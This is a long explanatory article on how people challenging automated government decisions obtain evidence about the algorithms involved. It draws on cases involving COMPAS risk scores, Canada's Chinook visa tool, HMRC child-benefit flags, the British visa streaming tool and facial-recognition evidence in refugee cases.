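# Getting the Evidence: How People Who Challenge Automated Government Decisions Obtain Information About the Algorithm

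## What a challenger needs to know about an automated decision

Governments use software to score defendants, flag benefit claimants, raise debts and sort visa applications. An automated decision is a government decision made by software, or by an official relying on its output. The person affected can usually ask a court or tribunal to review it. In most kinds of case that person has to show what went wrong, but the agency or the company that sold it the software holds the information needed to do so. Challengers can seek this information through several legal routes, including the official file, court-ordered exchange of documents, data-protection rights and freedom-of-information requests. Which routes are worth pursuing depends on what the person needs to find out.

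Glenn Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison in New York for his part, at sixteen, in a fatal armed robbery. In July 2016 a parole board turned him down, citing a high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial program that assigns people risk scores, which are numbers or bands meant to predict conduct such as reoffending. Rodríguez had a clean disciplinary record for the previous ten years. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, reported in Washington Monthly that he found a staff member had answered yes to question 19 on the COMPAS questionnaire, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. Rodríguez knew the answer was wrong but could not tell whether it had affected his score, because the supplier, Northpointe, treated the weights (the numbers that fix how much each input adds to a score) as a trade secret, meaning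 commercially valuable information that its owner takes steps to keep secret.

So he asked other inmates for their reports. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when a reassessment changed only that answer, from yes to no. This is good evidence, but it concerns someone else's score, and few people have two decades' worth of acquaintances willing to share their files. A rehabilitation coordinator then agreed in writing that his answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. The board still had the old score when it granted him parole at his next hearing, in January 2017.

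### Layers of information and the complaints they serve

Rodríguez complained that the facts were wrong. Other challengers complain that the tool counted something irrelevant or discriminatory, that it does not predict what it is supposed to predict, or that the agency had no legal power to decide this way. A challenger needs different information to support each complaint.

A challenger first needs to know that a tool played a part in the decision, since otherwise none of these complaints can begin. People do not always learn this. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) relays reports by the AI Now Institute, a research body, of American states that gave people no notice of a decision, an inadequate explanation, or too little information about how to appeal. Police departments across the United States went further with the Stingray, a device that imitates a phone mast to collect data from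 phones. They signed agreements with its maker to conceal that the device existed. Daniel Rigmaiden, defending himself from a prison cell, learned of it from one handwritten word in a 14,000-page court file. When an official signs the decision, the person also has to understand what the official did with the tool's recommendation, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out.

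A challenger who thinks a decision was based on wrong facts needs to know the inputs, which are the facts about her that the software used. She is well placed to check them because she knows her own life better than the agency does. In 2025 HMRC, the British tax authority, used Home Office travel data to look for parents who had moved abroad and were still drawing child benefit. It wrote to Jessica Paine that she had "left the UK" in March 2024. She told The Detail that she had been due to go to Mexico for work but never checked in (*Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*). The data record what passengers intend and may not reflect an actual departure, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Paine could spot the mistake because the letter gave a month.

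The output is the score, band or flag the system produces, and it is of little use on its own. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but cannot verify it, compare it with anyone else's or test what would change it. An output becomes useful when a challenger can compare it with other people's outputs, as Rodríguez found, or with the official's reasons, a comparison that may show that the official simply followed the output.

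The tool's weights, or its rules if it is a plain checklist, show which factors it counted and how heavily. They are the most direct evidence that it used an irrelevant or discriminatory factor, and they show whether a factual mistake affected the result. In a dispute over software that scored schoolteachers, a federal court in Texas said that teachers had to be able to replicate a score to check it for errors. The court found that without the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, they could not exercise their constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair procedure (described in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, 2020).

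Source code, a program's human-readable instructions, can matter even after the supplier has described its method. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe an audit of the code of FST, a program for analysing DNA. The audit found that FST left out weakly informative parts of the DNA profile. Nobody could have seen this design choice from the documentation, and it was later shown to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

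A challenger can sometimes learn what she needs without seeing the model's weights or code. If she can submit altered inputs and see how the score changes, she learns which answers matter. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes giving challengers a limited number of these test queries, along with the input values that the tool used. Cen and colleagues argue more generally that one kind of access can often substitute for another, so a challenger who is refused the model may still have other ways to get evidence.

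A challenger who argues that the tool is unreliable needs norm data and validation studies. Norm data are the records of earlier people against whom the tool ranks or calibrates a new person. A validation study tests whether the tool's predictions come true in the population where the agency uses it. Both become outdated. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, 54% of the matches it investigated were ineligible claimants, compared with 38% in the first full rollout. Between the two, HMRC dropped an upfront check against payroll records and extended the search from the last twelve months of travel to the last five years. But HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. If HMRC is right, the flags may have been as good as before and the eligibility check easier to pass. An outsider could check this only with the individual results.

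Who ran the study matters too. The developer of TrueAllele, another DNA program, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies presented to a New Jersey court in support of the program.

Logs record which version of the system ran on the day of the decision, what data it used and what the official saw on the screen. If they exist, they can support any of the complaints. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) treats such records as a precondition for a challenge, because a person cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody recorded. Suppliers also update and retire their models, so the version that produced a decision may be gone by the time of the hearing. In Canada, visa officers worked from spreadsheets in a program called Chinook, and those spreadsheets were not kept past the end of the day.

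The contract and the legal advice behind the system are the last kinds of evidence, and they bear on the complaint that the agency had no power to act as it did. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), an administrative body cannot exercise authority that the legislature never delegated to it. A challenger who knows what the software does can often argue the point from the statute alone. Internal advice also shows what officials knew about doubts over their legal power, and when, which is why the advice that the Australian government withheld about Robodebt, its automated debt scheme, mattered so much. The contract shows what the supplier undertook to deliver and what the agency agreed to keep secret. Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, found American governments buying decision tools under contracts with sweeping protections for trade secrets, so an agency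 may already have given up its freedom to answer when a challenger asks for information.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a benefits agency uses a tool to pick claimants for investigation. The tool adds 2 points for each missed report, 3 points if the claimant is under 25 and 1 point for each recent change of address, and it flags anyone with 6 points or more. One claimant's file shows a missed report, an age of 23 and two changes of address, but a clerk entered the same move twice.

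| Input | Points on the file | Points after correction |
|---|---|---|
| One missed report | 2 | 2 |
| Under 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Changes of address | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

If she has only the inputs, she can find the duplicate but cannot tell whether it caused the flag. If she also has the weights, she can see that it did not, since her corrected score of 6 is still high enough to be flagged. A lawsuit about the duplicate would have won her, at best, a new decision with the same result. She can also use the weights to make a better complaint, because age accounts for half of her corrected score, and a 25-year-old claimant with the same record would have 3 points and no flag. Whether that is unlawful depends on the discrimination law that applies and on the agency's reason for counting age.

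Suppose a validation study finds that 120 of 1,000 people flagged by the tool had broken a rule. The other 88% had not, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the flag is useful. The agency also needs to check people without a flag. If it finds 30 rule-breakers among 1,000 of them, flagged people are four times as likely to have broken a rule. If it finds 120, the flag is worthless. What the agency does with a flag matters just as much, because a hit rate of 12% might justify a phone call but fall far short of justifying a stopped payment. HMRC had a hit rate of 38% and suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

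### Kinds of proceeding and the burden of proof

How much of this the claimant ever sees depends on the kind of case she brings.

In judicial review a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, usually on the papers the official had. In England and Wales the claimant must file her facts, grounds and evidence at the start, and each ground must identify the rule the authority broke. The ordinary duty to disclose documents in a civil case does not apply. Instead, a duty of candour obliges every party to put the relevant facts before the court, including those that hurt its own case. *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025*, from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes disclosure orders as "rarely necessary" for this reason. This works well if the department's lawyers realise that a scoring rule is a relevant fact. If they see the tool only as office equipment,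 the claimant may have no way of knowing what to ask for.

A tribunal that hears an appeal on the merits decides whether the agency's decision was right. It can typically take new evidence and substitute its own decision. Some appeals go to a court instead. In Canada, when a statute grants an appeal to a court, the court decides questions of law for itself, without the deference it would show in judicial review. A tribunal may be the best forum for the invented claimant, because she can win by proving that she broke no rule, without learning anything about the tool, though it would go on flagging people under 25.

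A civil suit, for damages or for an order that the agency stop, gives the widest access because it brings discovery, in which each side can be ordered to hand over documents, data and testimony. In American federal courts, a request must be relevant to the claim and proportionate to the cost of answering it. Cen and colleagues point out that the claimant needs supporting information to justify her request, but the other side need not produce that information until she has justified it. Discovery also takes months or years, and in practice it requires lawyers.

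In criminal sentencing, the defendant normally sees the score in the report that the judge reads, and may see the inputs. To get more, he generally has to persuade the judge that the material is probably relevant. If its owner claims a legal privilege over it, he often has to show that it could be necessary to his case, which is hard when he has never read it. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whose sentencing court used COMPAS, could review his answers and scores but not the method used to calculate the scores.

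People and organisations can also challenge the law that authorises a system, as Dutch campaigners did with SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. They do not need to show an error in anyone's file. They can draw on the legislation, the official papers behind it and whatever the government chooses to tell the court in its defence. In human-rights cases, the state usually has to justify the law once the claimants show that it interferes with a protected right.

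Elsewhere the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact is not established, tends to fall on the challenger. In Canadian judicial review, the party challenging a decision must show that it is unreasonable, according to a passage of *Vavilov* quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II*. If the invented agency withholds its validation study, a court applying such a rule will treat the tool's unreliability as unproved, and the claimant will lose on that point. Agencies can also shift the burden in practice long before any hearing. HMRC stopped parents' payments and then asked them to prove that they lived in the UK, some through a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

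Stewart tried to measure how much access to evidence helps challengers, using 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions by governments and private companies between 2012 and 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. All four challengers who received a good explanation but no evidence lost. Stewart warns that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and that strong cases may be the ones that win disclosure. Stewart also coded all the cases alone and, in borderline ones, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that are more likely to win regardless of what they were given. The difference in success rates is probably real, but its size is not a reliable measure of how much evidence helps.

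### Three recurring reasons for refusal

In criminal cases, the reason challengers are most often given for being refused information is commercial secrecy. Cen and colleagues examined 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, has told courts that disclosure would let rivals copy the program and put him out of business. His main competitor, STRmix, gives defendants access to its code under a protective order, which limits disclosure to named people and to use in that lawsuit. STRmix claimed 54% of the American market when Wexler wrote. Its developer conceded to her that material can leak despite a protective order, but he had decided to accept the risk. New York City's medical examiner also claimed secrecy for a forensic program, though the office had written it with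 public money and had no business to protect.

Agencies also fear that people will game the system. Wexler agrees that if anyone could predict a tax audit, fraudsters would avoid getting caught. But the objection is stronger for some factors than for others. In the invented tool, nobody can game the points for being under 25. People who learn that a missed report costs 2 points will report on time, which the agency wants anyway. Only the points for address changes encourage people to hide them. The objection is also much stronger against publishing the rules than against showing them to one claimant and her lawyer. Stewart would limit test queries to 50 and, for fraud detection, require them to go through licensed representatives.

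The remaining argument is that the tool only assists an official, who made the decision. If a court accepts it, every other layer becomes irrelevant and the agency need not defend its secrecy. Stewart answers that if the score influenced the official, the agency should account for it, and if it did not, it is unclear why the agency bought it. This does not cover every case, since a score might only be used to choose which files an officer opens first. The argument can also hurt the party that makes it. The insurer UnitedHealth, sued over software that predicted whether elderly patients needed further care, replied that the tool merely guided its physicians. Its policies had promised patients that physicians would decide, and the claim for breach of that promise went ahead.

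## Visa triage and the official record of the decision

A person who wants a court to review a visa refusal usually starts with only a letter that lists the grounds. In Canada she can ask for the officer's computer notes, which the courts treat as part of the reasons. She then needs the Federal Court's permission, called leave, to proceed. If she gets it, the visa office must file the decision record, which Canadian lawyers call the certified tribunal record. Under Rule 17 of the court's immigration rules, it must contain every relevant document that the office holds. It gives her no way to question the people who built the software, as a party to an American lawsuit might do in discovery.

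If the applicant thinks something is missing from the record, she can file a motion for an order to produce it. The court will grant the order only if the material is relevant to the errors she has alleged. To decide this, judges identify the "real essence" of her application and ask which documents bear on it. The test comes from a Federal Court of Appeal ruling on Rule 317, which serves the same purpose outside immigration law. Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court applied it to visa software in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024).

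If a student complains that the officer ignored her study plan, the plan and the officer's reasons are relevant. The software is relevant only if she also alleges that it caused an error, and she has to start her case before she sees the record.

### Chinook and the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool

Chinook is an Excel-based tool that the Canadian immigration department developed in 2018 to cope with a growing number of temporary visa applications. The refusal rate for international students rose from 34% in 2018 to 53% in 2020, and more refused students went to court. According to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, the department disclosed Chinook in a judicial review, when government lawyers filed an affidavit (a sworn statement) from one of the tool's developers.

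Chinook takes applicants' details from the department's main case system and sets them out in columns, so that an officer does not have to click through several screens. One module shows facts such as age and marital status. Another contains ready-written reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. Officers can type working notes as they go, and the tool can display risk indicators, which alert them to trends that worry the department. They must enter the decision itself in the main system. The department deletes the Chinook material every day.

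IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. It also reports efficiency gains of 18% to 30% in a sample study from December 2020, which it attributes to shorter delays from slow systems and connections. It denies that officers review applications less thoroughly as a result. The efficiency figure doesn't show whether that is true, since officers who read less would also finish sooner.

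The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool is a separate system that comes closer to prediction. According to expert evidence in Mehrara's case, it scans every incoming temporary visa application for data that match a high-risk pattern. Algorithms build these patterns by searching past applications for features linked to bad outcomes, such as officers later finding that a student had lied. An officer in a risk assessment unit receives a summary, decides whether to investigate, and passes any results to the visa officer. The department can also add trends found by the tool to Chinook as risk indicators.

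Such patterns may reflect whom officers chose to investigate in the past as much as who lied. Outsiders have little chance of checking, since IRCC withholds the keywords behind its indicators because it says publishing them could encourage fraud. IRCC also keeps no overall statistics on the indicators' use, so even the department may be unable to tell whether they affect one nationality more than another.

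### The first court cases

The government itself first asked a court to approve the way it kept Chinook records. In the Federal Court case *Ocran v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2022), a Ghanaian woman challenged the refusal of a permit to study in Calgary. She had not complained about the record, but the minister's lawyers asked the court to decide whether records were deficient because the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets. They filed an affidavit in support, and she objected to it.

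The judge declined to rule on the question because the two sides did not dispute the record, and left it for a case in which they did. Ocran lost on ordinary grounds. If the judge had decided the question, the department might have won approval for its record-keeping in a case where the applicant had no reason to gather evidence against it. Christian (2022) observes in *Canada Study Permit Litigation* that the department never got that approval. The department nevertheless told the parliamentary committee that the outcome supported its position, though it conceded that Ocran had not challenged the tool.

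Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, challenged an officer's refusal to give him a work permit to start an elevator business in Canada. He argued that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. In *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the Federal Court judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled input for the decision, which is more than the department admits. But he held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. He said the court's task was to examine the decision and the record, and that looking into the tool would "elevate process over substance".

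Haghshenas also complained that the officer's notes had not come with the refusal letter. The judge replied that an applicant who wants the working file must ask for it. Asking is of little use for Chinook material, because the department has probably deleted it by the time an applicant hears of the refusal.

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which another applicant, Raja, argued that Chinook had made the process unfair. He lost because he had no evidence that it had caused the officer to overlook anything. In a later ruling summarised on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, the court rejected a woman's concerns about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence". It relied on four earlier decisions, including those on Haghshenas and Raja, to support the view that using Chinook is not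 suspect in itself.

### Mehrara's case

Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers brought evidence in her case. Mehrara was an Iranian who had run a production business until the pandemic halted it. She had a place on a master's programme in global management at a Canadian university, but an officer refused her study permit, doubting that she would go home. Her son's visa was refused as a result. The officer noted in the file that Chinook had assisted with it.

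The lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit by William Tao, an immigration lawyer and graduate student who researches automation in Canadian government. Exhibits, including a Chinook user manual, took up 1,046 of the pages. The minister asked the judge to strike out the whole affidavit. A court on judicial review normally refuses evidence that the official did not have, but it makes exceptions for general background and for evidence of procedural defects. The judge admitted the affidavit on those grounds and gave no weight to its many passages of legal argument. An applicant can therefore show a Canadian court how a tool works if someone has already gathered the documents, which in this case were not in the decision record.

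Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer, keeping her from using her own judgment. The judge found this speculative. The lawyers had estimated how little time the officer could have spent on the file, but they had not tested their assumptions, and the minister disputed the result. The lawyers also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that an officer has considered all the evidence. The judge kept the presumption, which means officials don't have to list every document they read.

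Mehrara's lawyers also argued that the record was incomplete because the court could not see what the officer had seen. Canadian courts have set decisions aside when documents an applicant had submitted were missing from the record, because nobody could confirm that the official had received them. The judge thought this case was different because nothing Mehrara had sent was missing. Her lawyers should have filed a Rule 17 motion, but they had not because they believed the department had nothing left to produce. The judge decided the question as if they had filed one.

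The working notes were the only information in the spreadsheets that was not also in the main case system. The user manual compares them to a "post-it note". The judge held that they record an officer's passing thoughts, which the final reasons replace, and that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to go through them all.

The judge took the risk indicators more seriously. Tao's affidavit raised legitimate concerns about how the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool might mine data, and biased categories could reach officers if the department imported them into Chinook. But it also contained evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process between the two systems. The main system showed "N/A" for Mehrara, the entry it gives when no indicator applies, and the officer testified under cross-examination that she did not know what the indicators were. The judge concluded that they had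 played no part in the decision.

The judge regarded the spreadsheets themselves as a way of arranging information held elsewhere. Mehrara's lawyers alleged that they also generated statistics. Tao could not say whether Chinook still showed officers historical trends, and the judge saw no cause for concern. Tao's uncertainty is weak evidence of what officers saw, because Tao was an outsider and the department has deleted the screens. The judge also cited an affidavit about Chinook and the officer's own testimony, which support the finding better, but applicants have no spreadsheet to check them against.

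Mehrara won anyway. The officer had written that her ties to Iran were weaker because her child would travel with her, but had not explained why this mattered when her spouse would stay behind. The officer had also called her studies illogical without answering her detailed account of why management training would help her run a workshop. The judge found the refusals unreasonable and sent both applications to a different officer.

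The judge warned that the record might not be good enough in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators, so the daily deletion of Chinook material "may not reflect best practice". The judge added that the principle that officials must justify their use of power would be "hollow" without a basic understanding of how they use it. The judge did not order the department to change anything.

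The department says the practice protects privacy because it avoids creating a new database of personal information. This doesn't explain why it could not keep the relevant row of the spreadsheet in the applicant's existing file until the deadline for a court challenge has passed.

### Whether the reasons are enough

To obtain Chinook material, applicants must connect the tool to an error, but that material may be the only evidence of the connection. The Federal Court answered Mehrara that an applicant does not need the whole file to show that an officer ignored important evidence, because comparing the officer's reasons with what she submitted will reveal the omission.

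Her own victory supports this, as do two other cases from 2023 that Karas and Asadi describe. In Safarian's case, the officer's notes consisted largely of stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook, and the court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In Khosravi's case, the officer had not responded to the applicant's explanation of her career change. The judge recognised that a tool might give officers a truncated view of an application, but did not find that Chinook had caused the error.

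Written reasons are less useful for detecting a risk indicator's influence when they are plausible. Suppose an applicant's bank letter comes from a branch that a risk indicator associates with forgery. The officer writes that her savings appear too recent to be reliable, a plausible reason she might have received without any indicator. She cannot tell whether the indicator influenced the decision by comparing the reasons with her application.

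She may still be able to get the evidence, because the department says any indicator on an application appears in the notes in the main system. If that is right, she can plead the indicator from the start and file a Rule 17 motion, and the judge's closing remarks in Mehrara's case would help her. An applicant who suspects the officer glanced at her file and picked a refusal from the menu has no such clue. Nor does someone who believes the department treats a whole nationality more harshly, since one person's file cannot show a pattern.

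The judge also said that if a motion turns up nothing, the court should take the absence of relevant information into account when it decides whether the official has justified the decision. This could make deletion risky for the department, but apparently no applicant has yet benefited from it. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary in Administrative Law Matters, sums up what the ruling entitles applicants to know about such tools as "not much at all". Its author knew of no Canadian case in which an applicant had shown the necessary link, and suggested access-to-information requests and law reform instead. Karas and Asadi's July 2026 survey of the cases discusses no decision later than Mehrara's.

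### Photographs in refugee cases

A challenger is in a stronger position when the state openly uses a match or score as evidence against her, because she does not have to prove that it affected the decision.

Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh had refugee status in Canada as Somalis. The government applied to cancel it, arguing from photographs that the women were actually two Kenyan students. The women suspected that border officials had used Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, and asked how the government had made the comparison. The government refused to explain, citing the Privacy Act, and the refugee tribunal accepted the refusal. The tribunal also reasoned that the border agency would certainly not have used Clearview, because the company had stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020. The women pointed out that officials had collected the photographs in 2016 and 2017.

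In the Federal Court's *Barre v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2022), Justice Avvy Go held that the tribunal was wrong to admit the comparisons while excusing the government from disclosing how it had made them. The section of the Privacy Act that the tribunal cited deals with people's requests for their own data, and with information that the federal police gather while working for a province or municipality, neither of which applied to the case. The judge also found it curious that the government had invoked a privacy law when the only information it had disclosed was the two students' personal data. The tribunal had accepted the comparisons on the minister's "say-so", without considering whether to inspect the withheld information itself.

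The judge did not find that anyone had used facial recognition, but she thought the method mattered because software might be more likely to misidentify women of colour. If an analyst had compared the photographs, she thought the tribunal still needed to know that. The women had cited a study in which error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study tested programs that classify people by gender, so its figures do not apply directly to programs that match two photographs, but they are a reason to ask which program an agency used. The judge returned the case to a new panel and declined to restore the women's status herself.

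The limits on new evidence can also work against the government. When another refugee, Kasim Osman Ali, asked how officials had compared his photographs, the government again refused to tell the tribunal. It then sent the court an affidavit about its methods. In *Ali v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), the Federal Court disregarded the affidavit because the government could have given this evidence to the tribunal. Ali won because the tribunal had relied on the photographs without dealing with other evidence, including that he and the Kenyan student had reported arriving nine days apart at different airports. He had already dropped his request for an order to disclose the methods, partly because of what he had learned from the affidavit.

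Justice Battista of the Federal Court decided a similar case, *Ali v. Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness* (2024), less than three months before Mehrara's. He held that refugees who face losing their status are entitled to know where the evidence came from and what method produced it. A government lawyer's assurance that someone had matched the photographs manually was not enough.

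The judge's reasons do not apply to a visa applicant. The refugee has an adversarial hearing and no right of appeal, and stands to lose protection that Canada has already granted and possibly permanent residence. A visa applicant has no unqualified right to enter Canada and must persuade the officer to admit her, so the courts require much less procedural protection. Refugees do not always succeed either. In one case the court held that the refugee had waived the point. In another it held that the refugee had asked only for an assurance that officials had not used facial recognition, and had received it.

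### The British streaming tool

Courts in England and Wales rely on the duty of candour where Canadian courts rely on a certified record. To fulfil this duty, an official usually explains the decision in a witness statement and attaches the important documents. The official could describe a spreadsheet that no longer exists, which would be missing from a bundle of surviving papers. But the department can end the case before it has to give a full account.

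In 2019 the British press criticised the Home Office, the interior ministry, for using a secret algorithm to sort visitor visa applications. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, worked with Foxglove, a non-profit that challenges government algorithms, to find out how the algorithm worked. The Digital Freedom Fund, which paid for their litigation, says this took a long time. Its funding began with an emergency grant for a pre-action letter, which sets out a claimant's complaint before a lawsuit.

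They learned that the algorithm, known as the streaming tool, rated each application red, amber or green. Caseworkers were supposed to spend more time on red applications, and had to justify approving one to a more senior officer. In a letter to Foxglove, the Home Office acknowledged that nationality was "one of the relevant factors". The Home Office had a list of suspect nationalities, and the tool automatically gave applicants with those nationalities a red rating. Other nationalities could contribute to a red or amber rating when combined with other factors. The Home Office did not disclose the exact weights, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

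Caseworkers approved about 99.5% of green applications and 48.59% of red ones. Foxglove argued that this suggested confirmation bias, with caseworkers giving more weight to whatever counted against an applicant when they saw a red rating. The gap alone does not prove this, because a tool that accurately identified weak applications would also produce one. A better test would compare decisions on similar applications with different ratings, but only the Home Office had the files needed to do that.

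Foxglove could also cite a 2017 report in which the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool". This mattered because ministers had authorised using nationality only to select applications for more rigorous examination. If the rating influenced the result, the Home Office had gone beyond that authority and could face a discrimination claim.

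JCWI argued that the system was irrational because it was circular. A nationality could join the suspect list because it was associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as things like overstaying. Applicants with a red rating were more likely to be refused, and their refusals counted as further adverse events that helped keep the nationality on the list. Once the claimants knew the rule for listing nationalities, they could show the circularity without relying on the weights or testing any applications.

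On 3 August 2020, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. They denied that the tool was discriminatory, but promised that the Home Office would disregard nationality until the redesign was finished, which was due by 30 October. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), published by Monckton Chambers, the chambers of two of JCWI's barristers, reports that the Home Office also undertook to carry out and disclose equality and data-protection impact assessments for any new system. The chambers called the case the first known successful challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system, although a Dutch court had ruled against SyRI that February.

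The claimants had achieved their immediate aim, but no court decided whether the tool was lawful or whether the duty of candour required the Home Office to reveal the weights. Applicants whom caseworkers had refused after a red rating therefore had no judgment to rely on. The promise to disclose assessments applied to the tool's replacement. Campaigners used freedom-of-information requests to seek information about another Home Office tool, which was used to triage marriages.

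## Trade secrets and risk scores: Loomis and Flores

When an agency buys a scoring tool, the vendor can oppose disclosure even if the agency does not. Northpointe kept the formula for its COMPAS risk scores secret, so Eric Loomis could not check how his scores were calculated, but Wisconsin's highest court still upheld his sentence. Less than five years later, a federal court in New York ordered the company to give two of its formulas and the data behind them to lawyers for a group of parole applicants.

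### How a trade-secret objection works

US federal law gives trade secrets no absolute privilege against disclosure. The Supreme Court held this in 1979, and Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy of the federal district court for the Southern District of New York applied the rule to COMPAS in September 2021, in the parole case *Flores v. Stanford*.

In a federal civil suit, the challenger first asks for the material, and she can ask the supplier directly even if she is suing only the agency. The supplier replies that the material is a trade secret and asks the judge for a protective order. To get one, it must show good cause, ordinarily by showing that disclosure would cause a specific and serious injury. The challenger must show that the material is relevant to her claim and that she needs it. Federal courts define relevance broadly, so need is often harder to show.

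The judge then weighs the challenger's need for the material against the supplier's risk. A major factor is whether the person who will read it helps a rival company make business decisions, because she might unintentionally use what she learns. The judge also considers how likely an accidental leak is, how badly a restriction would hurt the challenger's case, and whether other experts have similar skills.

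The judge can refuse disclosure, order it without conditions, or order it with conditions. In commercial lawsuits, judges routinely impose conditions, usually that only the lawyers, and sometimes their experts, may see the material. This makes sense when two competing manufacturers sue each other. But the standard order also keeps the formula from a prisoner, even though he does not compete with Northpointe.

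Many states also have a trade-secret privilege in their evidence codes, usually with an exception for cases in which secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Under such a privilege, the owner can refuse to disclose the secret unless the challenger overcomes the privilege, whereas the federal civil rule requires the owner to justify the restriction it wants.

### Loomis's sentence

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, arose from a drive-by shooting in La Crosse in February 2013. Prosecutors believed Loomis was the driver. He said he had only driven the car later, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped three other charges, but under Wisconsin practice the judge could still take them into account.

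The corrections department prepared a report for the sentencing judge and attached a COMPAS assessment. The tool uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial failure, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. He did not object to a separate part of the assessment, which covers needs such as housing and drug treatment.

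The department warned in the report that nobody should use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015), by Loomis's lawyer, Michael Rosenberg, quotes a passage in which the department also wrote that COMPAS was not designed to predict whether a person would commit a particular type of offence. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores showed a "high risk of violence" and should help determine the sentence.

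The judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused, saying that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The state's Court of Appeals sent the case to the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

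By then Loomis had his three scores and a list of 21 questions about his criminal history, with the answers the department had recorded. He did not have the weights, the method of calculation or the norm data. He argued that not having this information violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He also argued that a score built from group statistics denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool had improperly factored in his gender.

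### Why the Wisconsin court accepted the secrecy

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the court, and no justice dissented. She first considered two earlier rulings on secret evidence. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court found it unconstitutional for a judge to impose a death sentence based partly on information that the lawyers had never seen. A Wisconsin appeal court later gave defendants in non-capital cases a right to see their presentence reports, because nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct errors in them. Loomis argued that withholding the formula was like withholding a page of the report. Bradley replied that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge and could dispute the scores in it.

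This difference matters, since Horne had no private information to hold against Loomis. But the Wisconsin appeal court wanted defendants to see their reports so that mistakes would be found, and judges and defendants can't find mistakes in a formula they can't see.

Bradley also relied on Northpointe's published guide for COMPAS users, in which the company said that the scores were based largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors that can change, such as drug abuse and criminal associates. The assessment listed the questions about Loomis's history, so he could check that the answers were right.

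Checking his answers would have let Loomis catch an error, as it did for Glenn Rodríguez. But Bradley wrote that Loomis could verify his assessment only "to the extent" that it depended on his answers and public records. His answers included twelve arrests in total and four new charges or arrests while on probation. An arrest on probation could count under both questions. Without the weights, he could not tell whether this was a sensible way to treat a serious warning sign or whether it exaggerated his record.

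The court thought Loomis could also challenge the scores by pointing to other facts about himself. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with about 10% of assessments because of circumstances that the tool ignores, and the court wanted judges to use similar discretion. But nobody can do this reliably without knowing what goes into the score, because the tool may have already counted the fact in question. The following year, the Texas court in the schoolteachers' case was stricter and required enough information to replicate a score.

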